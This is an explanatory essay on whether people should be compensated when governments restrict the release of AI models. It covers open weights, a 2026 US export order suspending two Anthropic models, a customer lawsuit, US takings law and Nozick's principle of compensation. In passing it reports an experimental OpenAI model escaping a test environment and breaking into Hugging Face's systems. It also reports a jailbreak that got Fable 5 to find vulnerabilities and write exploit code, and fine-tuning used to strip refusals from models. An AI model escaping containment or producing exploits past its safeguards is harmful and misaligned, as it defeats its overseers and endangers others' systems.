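# Compensation for Restricting the Open Release of Powerful AI Models

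## What a release restriction takes away, and from whom

A release restriction is a rule or order that forbids or delays the publication of an AI model, or limits who may receive it. Governments consider such restrictions because a few people might use a powerful model to break into computer networks or make weapons. Restrictions also take something from the model's other users, most of whom would have harmed nobody. Compensation is money or a benefit in kind that makes up for a loss a lawful restriction imposes. Lawyers and philosophers have long debated when the public owes compensation to people it restricts for its own safety. The question is fairly new for AI models, and the answer depends on what a restriction takes away.

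### Open weights

An AI model's behaviour depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers that an expensive training process adjusts. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models private. People use these closed models through a website, an app or an API (a channel through which other software sends requests), and the company can cut off any user at any time. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, and anyone can then download, run and modify the model. Many of the leading open-weight models come from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. Open-weight is a weaker standard than open source. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that many developers publish the weights but withhold the training data or the full code, so outsiders can modify the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch.

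Publication is permanent because the weights are a file, and once strangers hold copies, neither the developer nor a government can recall them. Users can also remove the developer's safeguards at small cost by fine-tuning the model, which means training it a little further on new examples, so that it stops refusing dangerous requests. Licence terms are a weak substitute. Özcan and colleagues cite the allegation that the Chinese military used Meta's open models although Meta's licence forbade it. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, holds that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. For most purposes, a government's one good opportunity to act is before publication.

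The loss is limited because a ban on publishing new models doesn't affect the models people have already downloaded. A company that built its product on last year's weights can keep using them, but it loses the upgrade to the next version.

### Ban, delay, licence, controlled access

A flat ban permanently keeps the weights from everyone outside the developer, while the loss from a delay depends on how quickly models become outdated. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an August 2026 blog essay from Astral Codex Ten, puts the best open model about six months behind the best closed models, so a six-month delay would roughly double the gap.

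Licensing puts the burden of proof on the developer. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, describe an approval system modeled on drug regulation, in which a company must show through testing and analysis that a model is safe before releasing its weights or even offering API access. Safe models are approved, but late and at some expense. The United States has no general scheme of this kind. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 expressly did not authorize mandatory licensing of new models. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, contrasted that clause with the government's order against two closed Anthropic models ten days later.

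Structured access lets people use a model through a controlled service without possessing its weights. It preserves much of what a casual user wants, but users can't run the model offline or retrain it freely, and the provider can end access overnight. Özcan and colleagues would combine these tools in tiers, with more openness for models whose developers have demonstrated more safety.

### The four groups that lose

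A developer that is barred from giving away its model's weights loses the reach it hoped to gain in return. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* describes how Chinese companies gave up revenue in exchange for trust, brand recognition and worldwide adoption. That adoption can be large. By August 2025, other people had shared some 140,000 derivatives of Meta's Llama models and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen, according to AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025). A developer that trained a model expecting to publish it may also have wasted part of what it spent on training. However, it still owns the model and can usually sell access to it. The loss must vary widely between developers, since Meta suggested in 2025 that it might voluntarily keep its most capable future models closed. It is probably greatest for university groups and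 non-profits, which have no paid service to fall back on.

Companies that build on open models lose a cheap input and some independence from their suppliers. They can tune an open model to their own trade, keep customer data on their own machines, and ignore a vendor's change of policy. On 22 July 2026 the startup investor Y Combinator and 178 other founders and companies signed a letter against cutting off foreign open models. Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* recounts that the letter cited a survey in which nearly half of the responding founders used open-weight models in their products. That survey covered founders in Y Combinator's own network, so it is a rough guide at best. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that in mid-2026 Chinese models handled about 61% of the text passing through OpenRouter, a service that routes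 requests to many different models. OpenRouter's customers shop around, so the figure for business as a whole is surely lower.

For researchers, having the weights matters more than the price. An outside auditor who has them can look for hidden failure modes that the developer missed or did not mention. Security researchers can need them too. In July 2026, for example, an experimental OpenAI model escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the main public library of open models. According to preliminary accounts relayed by the Atlantic Council, Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack with hosted models, but safeguards blocked the work, so they used a Chinese open-weight model on their own machines. Safeguards that stop attackers can also stop investigators, and structured access would have helped only if the provider had made an exception.

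Ordinary users lose the option of owning an AI system outright. Astral Codex Ten compares the choice to that between free yeomen and corporate serfs. Someone who runs a model at home also avoids sending private questions to the company that made it, and people who never download a model may still pay less because open models compete with closed ones. Each user's loss is small and hard to prove. The restriction also protects these users, so some of them may gain more than they lose.

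Nobody has a good total for these losses. Özcan and colleagues, who favour tiered restriction, say that specific studies of the economic value of advanced open-weight models are scarce. They use related figures instead, such as an econometric estimate that open-source software will add about 2.2% to national output in the long run. That estimate covers decades of ordinary software, so it gives little idea of what a country would lose if one model stayed unpublished for a year.

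### Three questions, and some near neighbours

A claim for compensation raises three questions. People often answer them together, though they can come apart.

1. Does anyone owe the losers anything? Governments forbid harmful conduct all the time without paying for it: a factory that must stop poisoning a river gets no cheque. The AI case is harder because most of the people under the restriction were never going to poison anything.
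2. Who owes it? The treasury is the obvious candidate. Another is the set of people whom the restriction makes safer. A third is the sellers of closed models, who gain customers when an open rival disappears. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) makes the factual half of that last point: domestic rules that penalise open-weight systems privilege closed ones.
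3. How much? Full compensation would leave each loser as well off, by their own lights, as without the restriction. Smaller measures might cover only money already spent, or only the disadvantage relative to other people. Payment need not be cash, since a researcher might accept supervised access to the model instead.

Someone could consistently believe that researchers have a claim to compensation but developers don't, or that a claim is valid but the right amount is close to zero.

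Compensation also differs from damages, subsidies, and insurance for victims of AI. Damages are the remedy for a wrong, so a developer who sues for them claims that the government acted unlawfully. A developer can seek compensation while accepting that the restriction was lawful and wise. A subsidy encourages some activity and doesn't require an earlier loss. If Washington funded new American open models, startups might benefit, but the money would not have to reach the people whom a restriction had hurt. Insurance for victims of AI pays people harmed by a model after its release, whereas compensation pays people who lose out because a release was restricted, including would-be users.

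### The policy debate in late 2026

On 24 July 2026, a group of large technology companies published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter that compares open-weight models to the open-source software under most of the internet. Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon, Meta and more than a hundred others backed it, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed later. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* notes that most of the large backers have business interests in open models. Anthropic did not sign, but it came out against blanket bans a few days later, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026). Anthropic's statement supported only open models without dangerous capabilities, which Astral Codex Ten calls ambiguous because the industry expects open models to have dangerous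 hacking abilities within a year.

The proposal under discussion in Washington was narrower than a ban on open release. The Decoder, citing the New York Times, reported that the White House preferred targeted bans on particular Chinese models. The developers who lost out under such a ban would be foreign, and the American losers would be the companies, researchers and users who rely on the banned models. By mid-October the government had not imposed a general ban on Chinese models. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) instead found procurement bans and technical defences against copying. It found no Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List (the Commerce Department's trade blacklist) over allegations of copying American models.

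On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. The draft covers the weights of models above certain thresholds, such as models that have at least two trillion parameters and were trained on "important data". However, the Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* reports that technology already in the public domain would be exempt and that exports involving open-source AI could qualify for automatic licences. *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington, describes a potential shift in China's long-standing support for open models. The controls were still a draft on 20 November, when Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) described them, although a duty to register exports had applied since October.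 Some developers acted before the text was final. Alibaba unveiled its newest flagship model without the weights, and Tencent removed hacking functions from a model before release, as Ding and Anderson reported in November in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*.

On 2 December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, was still urging American lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). No general US ban on them appears to have passed by then.

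The case for permitting open release by default puts the burden of proof on those who would restrict it. AI Frontiers argues that governments should restrict a general-purpose technology only when it poses an unacceptable risk that no less burdensome measure can reduce, and only on evidence that deserves some confidence. The relevant risk is marginal risk, which is the risk an open release adds to what closed models and existing technology already make possible. If criminals can get the same help elsewhere, a ban takes a tool from honest users and prevents little harm. R Street's *Model Panic* would judge a restriction by whether gating one provider controls a capability or only who can use it easily. Firms can also reduce some of the risk by patching software or screening orders for synthetic DNA. Astral Codex Ten, which is neutral on open weights, adds a political reason to wait. It predicts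 that the first AI-assisted disasters will be small and that governments will clamp down hard after them, so a fight over a ban now would waste effort.

The case for restriction rests mainly on the fact that a government can permit release later but cannot reverse it. Özcan and colleagues warn against treating the absence of a catastrophe so far as evidence of safety, since a dangerous threshold might become visible only after someone had published and misused a model that crossed it. Evidence from 2026 strengthens the case. CNAS (2026) reported in August that, in tests by the US Commerce Department's AI evaluators, one DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online fraud, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them. Ding and Anderson add that, according to the security firm CrowdStrike, hackers used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14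 countries. This shows misuse but not how much risk the model added, because the same hackers might have managed with other tools. Still, it makes AI Frontiers' 2025 claim that the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages look dated.

The dispute over marginal risk affects whether compensation is the right remedy. If the marginal risk is small, the restriction imposes real losses for very little public safety, and lifting it may be better than compensating the people it affects. Compensation becomes a serious question when the restriction is justified but still burdens people who did nothing wrong.

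### Existing proposals to pay for AI restrictions

Very little published work seems to address what a restriction on releasing an AI model takes away, and from whom. *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* (Musser, 2026) comes closest. The Takings Clause of the US Constitution bars the government from taking private property for public use without compensation. In 1984 the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* that trade secrets count as property under the clause, and trade secrecy is often the only legal protection available for model weights. Elon Musk's company xAI made this argument when it sued to stop a California law that requires developers to publish information about their training data. A federal court refused a preliminary injunction in March 2026, and xAI appealed. Musser advises legislators to include a way to claim compensation, such as arbitration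 over the value of the secret, partly because an appeals court once struck down an entire tobacco disclosure law that lacked one.

This reasoning does not apply well to a release restriction. A disclosure law destroys a secret that the company wanted to keep, but a developer barred from open release still has its secret and can normally go on selling access to the model. It would therefore be hard for the developer to claim that the government has wiped out the property's whole value. It would need the looser test for partial losses, under which US courts consider the fall in value, the reasonable expectations behind the investment and the character of the government's act. Startups, researchers and users are in a weaker position still, because they own nothing in an unpublished model and so have no obvious claim under property law.

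Advocates of restriction have mostly acknowledged its costs without addressing compensation. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a worldwide halt to the most advanced AI development and concede that it would impose costs on industry and financial markets. They suggest attracting countries with benefits such as security and access to AI infrastructure, but these inducements to governments would not by themselves compensate anyone who loses from the halt. Mark and Scher examine free speech, administrative law and due process as legal obstacles to release approval, but do not devote a chapter to takings. Astral Codex Ten calls on safety advocates to admit openly the incidental damage their policies do to open weights, but does not address whether anyone should pay for it.

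Governments have confined people who might carry a disease, kept inventions secret, bought back guns and closed nuclear plants early. Most of the people affected had done no harm, but only some received money. The reasons that legislators, courts and philosophers gave in those cases are the best available material for judging a claim for compensation over a restricted AI release.

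## The 2026 US order that took two AI models offline

In June 2026 the US government restricted two of Anthropic's AI models three days after their release, and most customers lost access to them for nearly three weeks. Both are closed models, so the order was not a ban on open release. The case is still useful for studying compensation because the people it harmed can be identified. Anthropic's customers had accounts and contracts, and one of them sued, whereas nobody can list the people who would have downloaded a model that was never released.

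### From release to reinstatement

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that watch a conversation and block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted organisations for defensive security work. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the government's alarm to Amazon researchers, who had found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards so that it identified software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

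At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter signed by the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The Commerce Department can use such a letter to impose an export licence requirement on one company immediately, without the public consultation that a regulation needs. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic now needed a licence before it gave any foreign person access to either model, anywhere in the world. This included its own foreign employees in the United States. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

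The two sides disagreed about the danger. Rozenshtein reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the bypass could make a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* called the finding narrow and objected to the recall of a product used by hundreds of millions of people. The company later tested other models on the same material, and all of them could reproduce the exploit demonstration, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If that is right, this bypass added almost no risk. But Anthropic was testing its own product, and the government has not published its evidence.

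On 26 June a second letter exempted certain "trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Anthropic agreed in return to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to meet its commitments.

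Part of the users' loss continued after the order ended. Anthropic trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding.

### Legion's lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, sued the federal government in Washington on 23 June. Some of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada, so the order applied to them directly. According to the summary of the complaint in MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Legion claimed a "contractual right and license" to use Fable 5. It also argued that the order went beyond three statutes: the Export Control Reform Act, the main emergency-powers statute for trade, and the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies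 make decisions.

Legion said that the shutdown had sidelined its engineers, disrupted its product and cost it competitive ground that it could never regain. Its filing, quoted in The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model*, called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential". That is probably an exaggeration, because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days when it went offline, and Legion could still use the older Claude models. Anthropic's other customers lost Fable 5 at the same moment, so Legion fell behind only those competitors that relied on other suppliers. Legion also had a legal reason to describe its loss as one that money could not repair. Courts grant a preliminary injunction only against irreparable harm, which usually means harm that a later payment would not fix. A claim for compensation, however, requires a loss that can be measured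 in money.

Legion asked the court to annul the order and to suspend it while the case proceeded. None of the published accounts of the complaint mentions a demand for money, and The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) lists only those two requests. Legion's chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, explained the suit by telling reporters that the order set a dangerous precedent and asking what would stop the government from doing the same to OpenAI, according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*.

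Federal procedure also separates the two remedies. The Administrative Procedure Act lets people challenge an agency's decision but doesn't let them collect damages. Anyone who wants more than $10,000 from the federal government for a taking normally has to sue in a different court, the Court of Federal Claims, and has to accept there that the government acted within its authority, which Legion disputed in its main argument.

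*Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reported on 7 July that Legion had voluntarily dropped its claims, which ended the suit without a ruling. Once the order was lifted, a judge had nothing left to annul. A claim for money could have survived, because the Supreme Court held in *First English* (1987) that a government that repeals a rule still owes compensation for the period when the rule amounted to a taking. There is no sign that Legion pursued such a claim.

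### Who got money back

No report of the affair mentions a government payment to Anthropic, Legion or anyone else. Anthropic did refund some subscribers. VTC News' *Người dùng Claude Fable 5 chật vật đòi tiền từ Anthropic*, a Vietnamese report that draws on users' posts, says the company offered partial refunds to people who had bought or upgraded a plan between 9 and 14 June. Happy Mag's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 shutdown sparks backlash just four days after launch* says they had to cancel the plan before 20 June. Some American users complained that they had cancelled and received nothing. Europeans seem to have done better, since EU law lets consumers withdraw from many online purchases within 14 days for any reason.

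Subscribers who stayed got back some of the access time they had lost. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic included it in ordinary plans only until 7 July, which TweakTown's *Anthropic brings Fable 5 back, but customers get fewer free days* pointed out was less than the original offer. Anthropic later extended this to 19 July, which more than made up the difference. It then gave many subscribers $100 in credits, but Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 one-time free credits promotion* presents these as help with the move to pay-as-you-go pricing, so they don't count as compensation for the shutdown.

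A refund covers a different loss from the one Legion described. It returns the price of a service the customer didn't receive, but a company that pays $100 a month for a model may lose far more than $100 when its product stops working. Anthropic bore the cost of these refunds, although it was a target of the order. It also made commitments to the government, including dedicated staff for joint research and a significant allocation of computing power for government testing.

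Some of those who lost access had not paid anything that could be refunded. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, lost access while it was evaluating the two systems.

### Whether weights or a subscription count as property

The Takings Clause is the main route to compensation for a lawful restriction in American law. The government did not seize Anthropic's models, so a claim would have to allege a regulatory taking, meaning a regulation that burdens property so heavily that the government must pay as if it had taken the property. The claimant would first have to show that it owned something the clause protects.

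Model weights probably qualify as trade secrets under *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* if the developer guards them closely. The closest recent case is xAI's challenge to AB 2013, California's training-data law. The court accepted that information about training data could in principle be a trade secret, but it refused xAI an injunction in March 2026 because xAI had described its own data in general terms and had not shown how its datasets, or its ways of cleaning them, differed from its competitors'.

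A developer with secret weights would find that step easier, because the weights are a specific file that no competitor has. But it would then have trouble showing that the government had taken them. On 13 June, Anthropic still had exclusive possession of its weights and could study them or train them further, though for a few weeks it could not sell most people access to them.

A subscription is a weaker form of property. The Supreme Court has treated contracts as property since at least *Lynch v. United States* (1934), so Legion's reference to a contractual right was a reasonable starting point. But a customer who pays for access to a hosted model gets a service, and the terms often let the provider change or withdraw it. During the shutdown, Tech Jacks Solutions, a technology site, warned business customers that standard service agreements typically don't cover a suspension ordered by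 a government.

### The three Penn Central factors

Courts decide most regulatory takings claims using a test from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978). The owners of Grand Central Terminal wanted to build an office tower of more than 50 storeys on top of the station. The city refused because the station was a protected landmark, and the Supreme Court held that the city owed the owners nothing. The test considers economic impact, investment-backed expectations and the character of the government's action. The Court set no formula for weighing these factors, so outcomes are hard to predict, although owners usually lose.

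To measure **economic impact**, courts compare the value of the whole property with and without the regulation. The owners of Grand Central could not treat the air above the station as a separate asset that the city had destroyed. Anthropic's property would be at least the whole commercial life of the two models, and 18 days is a small part of that. Even very large losses can go uncompensated. In *Concrete Pipe* (1993), the Supreme Court cited earlier cases in which landowners lost about 75% and 92.5% of their land's value and received nothing.

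Temporary restrictions get no special rule. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002) the Court held that a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. A developer could fairly reply that an AI model, unlike land, would be obsolete after 32 months. If a model leads its market for six months, an 18-day suspension takes up about a tenth of that time, and a 32-month ban would take up all of it. This argument seems sound, but it would help much more against a long ban than against the June order.

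Under *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), a regulation that removes all economic value from land is normally a taking, and courts skip this balancing. TikTok invoked this rule against the 2024 law that required its Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell the app or lose its American business. The federal appeals court in Washington rejected the claim in December 2024 because ByteDance could still sell the app and so had not lost everything. The Supreme Court upheld the law the next month on free-speech grounds and did not rule on takings. Anthropic would have met the same objection, because it could have applied for licences, or built a nationality check and gone on serving Americans. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised developers and their customers to consider whether they now needed such checks. The Supreme Court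 in *Lucas* also warned owners of goods, as opposed to land, that new rules might make their property worthless.

Anthropic's strongest argument would be about **investment-backed expectations**. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the Commerce Department published opinions that remote use of software on someone else's servers was not an export. Mayer Brown notes that companies widely relied on these opinions and that the opinions were still on the department's website in June 2026. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought the department lacked the power to control it. A company that knew this had good reason not to expect the letter of 12 June.

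The government would answer that anyone who sells a dangerous technology should expect government intervention. Anthropic had worked with federal agencies on testing before the launch, and Rozenshtein points out that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued in an essay earlier that month that the government should be able to block models that pose unacceptable risks. But Amodei also asked for protection against arbitrary decisions, so the essay hardly counts as consent to this order.

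The same argument will be weaker for the next developer. In *Monsanto* the Court found that the company had a protected expectation only for pesticide data it gave the government between 1972 and 1978, when federal law promised confidentiality for trade secrets. After 1978 the law gave notice that officials might use and disclose the data, so a company that submitted it anyway had accepted those terms. Developers who train a model after June 2026 likewise know that Washington may restrict it at a few hours' notice. Oddly, under this test a government can weaken future claims by acting once without paying.

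**Character of the government's action.** Courts are most sympathetic to owners when the government occupies or seizes property, and least sympathetic when it prevents harm to the public, the traditional use of the police power. An order to keep hacking tools away from foreign intelligence services is close to the second case.

Anthropic could reply that the government had singled it out. The Supreme Court said in *Armstrong v. United States* (1960) that the Takings Clause stops the government from making a few people bear burdens that the public as a whole should bear. The June order named one company. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with comparable hacking abilities, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department was already in a legal fight with Anthropic, publicly celebrated. These facts would help show unfair treatment. However,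 a government that discovers a flaw in one product will naturally act on that product first.

Anthropic argued most forcefully that the order was pointless, but that argument would not help much with compensation. In *Lingle v. Chevron* (2005), the Supreme Court held that whether a regulation achieves its purpose is not part of the takings test. If other models could do everything the bypass allowed, that would be a reason to annul the order rather than to pay compensation.

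Anthropic would probably have lost on these factors because the suspension was short, the company kept its property, and the government acted in the name of national security. A permanent ban on a model that a developer had trained under clear official assurances would be a much closer case.

### Why customers' losses are hard to recover

Legion would have had a harder case than Anthropic, because the government regulated Legion's supplier rather than Legion itself. The leading precedent is *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923). Omnia had a contract to buy steel plate at a below-market price. During the First World War, the government requisitioned the steelmaker's entire output for a year, and Omnia got no steel. The Supreme Court refused compensation because, in its view, the government had taken the steel but had only frustrated the contract, which does not count as a taking.

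An even closer case is that of Air Pegasus, which was in much the same position as Legion. It ran a heliport in Washington, and its business collapsed when aviation authorities stopped helicopter flights over the city after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In 2005 a federal appeals court found that the company had no claim, because the authorities had restricted the airspace its customers used, in which it had no property right, and had not restricted the heliport itself.

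The order barred Legion's Canadian developers from using the models, but it affected most other customers less directly. It did not bar Americans, who lost access because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreigners. The government could blame Anthropic for having no system to check.

Even a customer who got past these obstacles might recover little, because compensation usually covers the market value of the property taken but not lost profits. In *Mitchell v. United States* (1925), the army took a family's land in Maryland for a weapons proving ground. The family received the price of the land but nothing for the corn-canning business that depended on it.

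The rule against customers' claims has a practical defence. Almost every regulation disrupts somebody's contracts, and if hundreds of millions of users could each bring a claim, the government might hesitate to recall a dangerous model. Customers can also partly protect themselves by keeping a second supplier. But they bear losses whether or not anyone compensates them, and leaving those losses out of the government's accounts makes a broad order look cheaper than a narrow one that takes more work to draft.

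Informal restrictions leave customers with even less recourse. OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners in late June at the government's request. Because OpenAI agreed, there was no order that the customers who had to wait could challenge in court. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, objected to "the government picking the customers", as The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models* reports.

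### What changes for open weights

If the Commerce Department had instead stopped a developer from publishing a model's weights, the developer would have owned the same kind of property as Anthropic but lost a different right over it, the right to give it away. In *Andrus v. Allard* (1979), the Supreme Court found no taking when Congress banned the sale of eagle feathers, including old ones that traders already owned, partly because the traders could still keep or donate them. A developer barred from open release is in nearly the reverse position, because it can sell access to its model but can't donate the model to the public.

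*Hodel v. Irving* (1987) partly supports the developer. Congress had abolished the right to pass on certain tiny shares of Native American land at death, and the Supreme Court found a taking even though many of the shares were worth very little. The complete loss of a basic property right can therefore matter more than the property's price. But *Hodel* concerned inheritance, which the law has protected for centuries, much longer than a right to publish a file that may help people break into computer networks.

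The economic factor would probably weigh against an open-weight developer's claim. The developer planned to charge nothing for the weights, and publication would have ended their value as a secret. It lost the adoption and reputation it hoped for, along with any paid services it expected to sell around the model. In *Andrus* the Court called the loss of future profits a "slender reed" for a takings claim. If the developer can still charge for access, its property might even be worth more after the ban than after publication.

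An open-weight developer's expectations might be stronger than Anthropic's, at least for now. American export rules have long exempted most software and technology that is already public, and the short-lived 2025 rule that put advanced weights on the control list exempted published ones. But Rozenshtein thinks export controls apply most clearly to weights, since they are the technology itself, whereas a customer who uses a hosted model never receives them. The government's safety argument would also be stronger, because nobody can recall published weights.

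An open-weight developer could also argue that a ban violates its right to free speech, a claim courts took seriously in the 1990s disputes over export controls on encryption. Winning would get the ban lifted, but it would not establish a general right to compensation for a lawful ban.

People who have already downloaded an open-weight model have a copy on their own machines, which is closer to ordinary property than Legion's subscription was. If the government ordered them to delete it, they could argue that they had lost a possession. Owners of bump stocks (devices that make a rifle fire faster) mostly failed with that argument when a federal rule made them give theirs up. People who were only waiting for a model own nothing in it, so any case for paying them has to rest on fairness.

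## Nozick's epileptic driver and the principle of compensation

The best-known moral argument for compensating restricted people is in the fourth chapter of Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nozick concludes that people who ban a risky activity for their own safety owe some compensation to those they stop. This is surprising because he defends a minimal state that protects people against force, theft and fraud and does little else, and he denies that a state may force some citizens to help others.

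Nozick needed this conclusion for his reply to anarchists, who object that no state has the right to stop a peaceful person from punishing wrongdoers himself. He answers that other people may stop him if his methods are unreliable, such as reading tea leaves, but must compensate him for leaving him defenceless. The cheapest way to do that is usually to protect him. So in this theory, the state's duty to protect people who can't afford protection is a form of compensation. Nozick argues for the duty to compensate with an everyday example, a man with epilepsy whom the public forbids to drive.

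### Why people can't simply act and pay afterwards

Nozick pictures a person's rights as a boundary that others may not cross without consent. One possible rule would let anyone cross it as long as he fully compensated the victim afterwards. Under that rule nobody would need to ban risky driving, because the driver would pay for any damage he caused.

One of Nozick's several objections to this rule concerns the price. Suppose an owner would accept $100 for the use of her field and a neighbour would pay up to $500. If they bargain, they will settle on a price in between. If the neighbour may use the field first and pay full compensation later, he pays $100 and keeps the whole gain, and Nozick sees no reason why he should.

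Nozick's more interesting objection is about fear. Someone who hears that an acquaintance broke an arm and collected $2,000 may think the acquaintance lucky. But if a stranger tells him "I may break your arm next month, and if I do I'll pay you $2,000", he will spend the month afraid. If a society permitted assault as long as the attacker paid compensation, many people would live in fear. An attacker might compensate his victim for the fear as well as the injury, but nobody would compensate the people who were afraid and never attacked. He thinks this gives the public a legitimate interest in banning such acts outright. The argument doesn't apply to crossings that people wouldn't fear even if they knew they might happen, such as someone borrowing their car and paying for all the inconvenience.

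Risky acts complicate the argument because a single act may carry too little risk of harm to frighten anyone, even though thousands of such acts together would. Nozick admits he can't say how small a risk must be before imposing it stops violating anyone's rights.

Money is another problem, because some people who take risks have no insurance and could never pay for the harm they might do. A victim who has died can't be paid at all. Nozick considers letting people sell, while alive, the right to whatever their estates would collect if someone killed them, but he concedes that this wouldn't fully compensate the actual victims. If the public lets uninsured people take serious risks anyway, the victims bear the burden of other people's freedom.

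Banning every act that might cross a boundary would be worse, since almost everything people do carries some risk to others, and drivers can't get consent in advance from every stranger they might hit. A ban also stops people who would never have hurt anyone. A particular driver with epilepsy might drive all his life without an accident, and Nozick asks why he should "bear the full burden of our inability" to tell in advance which drivers will turn out harmless.

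Nozick allows the ban but requires the people it makes safer to compensate the driver for the disadvantage they impose.

### The conditions of the principle

Nozick states the principle twice, and the two versions give different results for AI. The first version has these conditions:

- People generally do the activity.
- It plays an important role in their lives.
- Forbidding it to someone seriously disadvantages him.
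- Others forbid it to him because it might cause harm and he is especially dangerous when he does it.

When all these conditions hold, the people who forbid the activity for their own security must compensate him for the disadvantage. Driving in a country built around cars fits these conditions well, because almost everyone drives and a person who can't is cut off from jobs, shops and friends.

Nozick saw a problem with the first condition, which is that the same act can be described as a rare activity or a common one. Playing Russian roulette on a stranger is rare, but it is also a dangerous way of "having fun", which everyone does. Running an unusually hazardous factory process is also a way of "earning a living". Whether the principle required compensation would therefore depend on which description was chosen.

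His second version therefore drops the requirement that the activity be common, so only the ban's effect on the person matters. If a ban on acts that merely might harm others puts someone at a disadvantage compared with the normal situation, the people it protects must compensate him for that disadvantage. A manufacturer who loses his most profitable process to such a ban but has other profitable ones is worse off than before, but he gets no compensation. He can still make a living as other manufacturers do, so he is not disadvantaged in Nozick's sense. If the dangerous process were the only way he could earn a living, Nozick thinks perhaps he should be compensated.

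The principle also works as a rough test of whether a ban is worthwhile. If the extra safety benefits the public less than the ban disadvantages the people it restricts, the public will be unwilling to compensate them, and the ban won't happen.

### The driver's sum

Nozick gives the method for calculating the payment but no figures, so the ones below are invented. Suppose the driver would have spent $6,000 a year on a car, including insurance, fuel and repairs, and that taxis for the same journeys would cost $10,000. The public owes him only the $4,000 difference, because he can put the $6,000 he saves on the car toward the taxis.

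Full compensation would be higher. Suppose he also loved driving, and would want $1,500 a year to stop minding the loss. Suppose too that he had planned to deliver parcels at weekends, which would have earned him $3,000 more than the best weekend job he can do without a car.

| Item | Dollars a year |
| --- | --- |
| Taxis | 10,000 |
| Less the saved cost of the car | −6,000 |
| **Compensation for disadvantage** | **4,000** |
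| Lost pleasure of driving | 1,500 |
| Lost extra income from deliveries | 3,000 |
| **Full compensation** | **8,500** |

Nozick leaves out the last two losses because many people live normal lives without enjoying driving or delivering parcels. In *Nozick, prohibition, and no-fault motor insurance*, Toby Handfield takes this to show that disadvantage is measured objectively, regardless of how much a particular person valued the activity. He gives the example of a vigilante who loves hunting down the people who wronged him. The state may stop him and offer him ordinary police protection, and it doesn't owe him compensation for the lost enjoyment.

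A third possible measure, which Handfield calls market compensation, is the price the two sides would have reached by bargaining. If the driver's neighbours would pay up to $20,000 to keep him off the road, a good negotiator could get far more than $8,500 from them.

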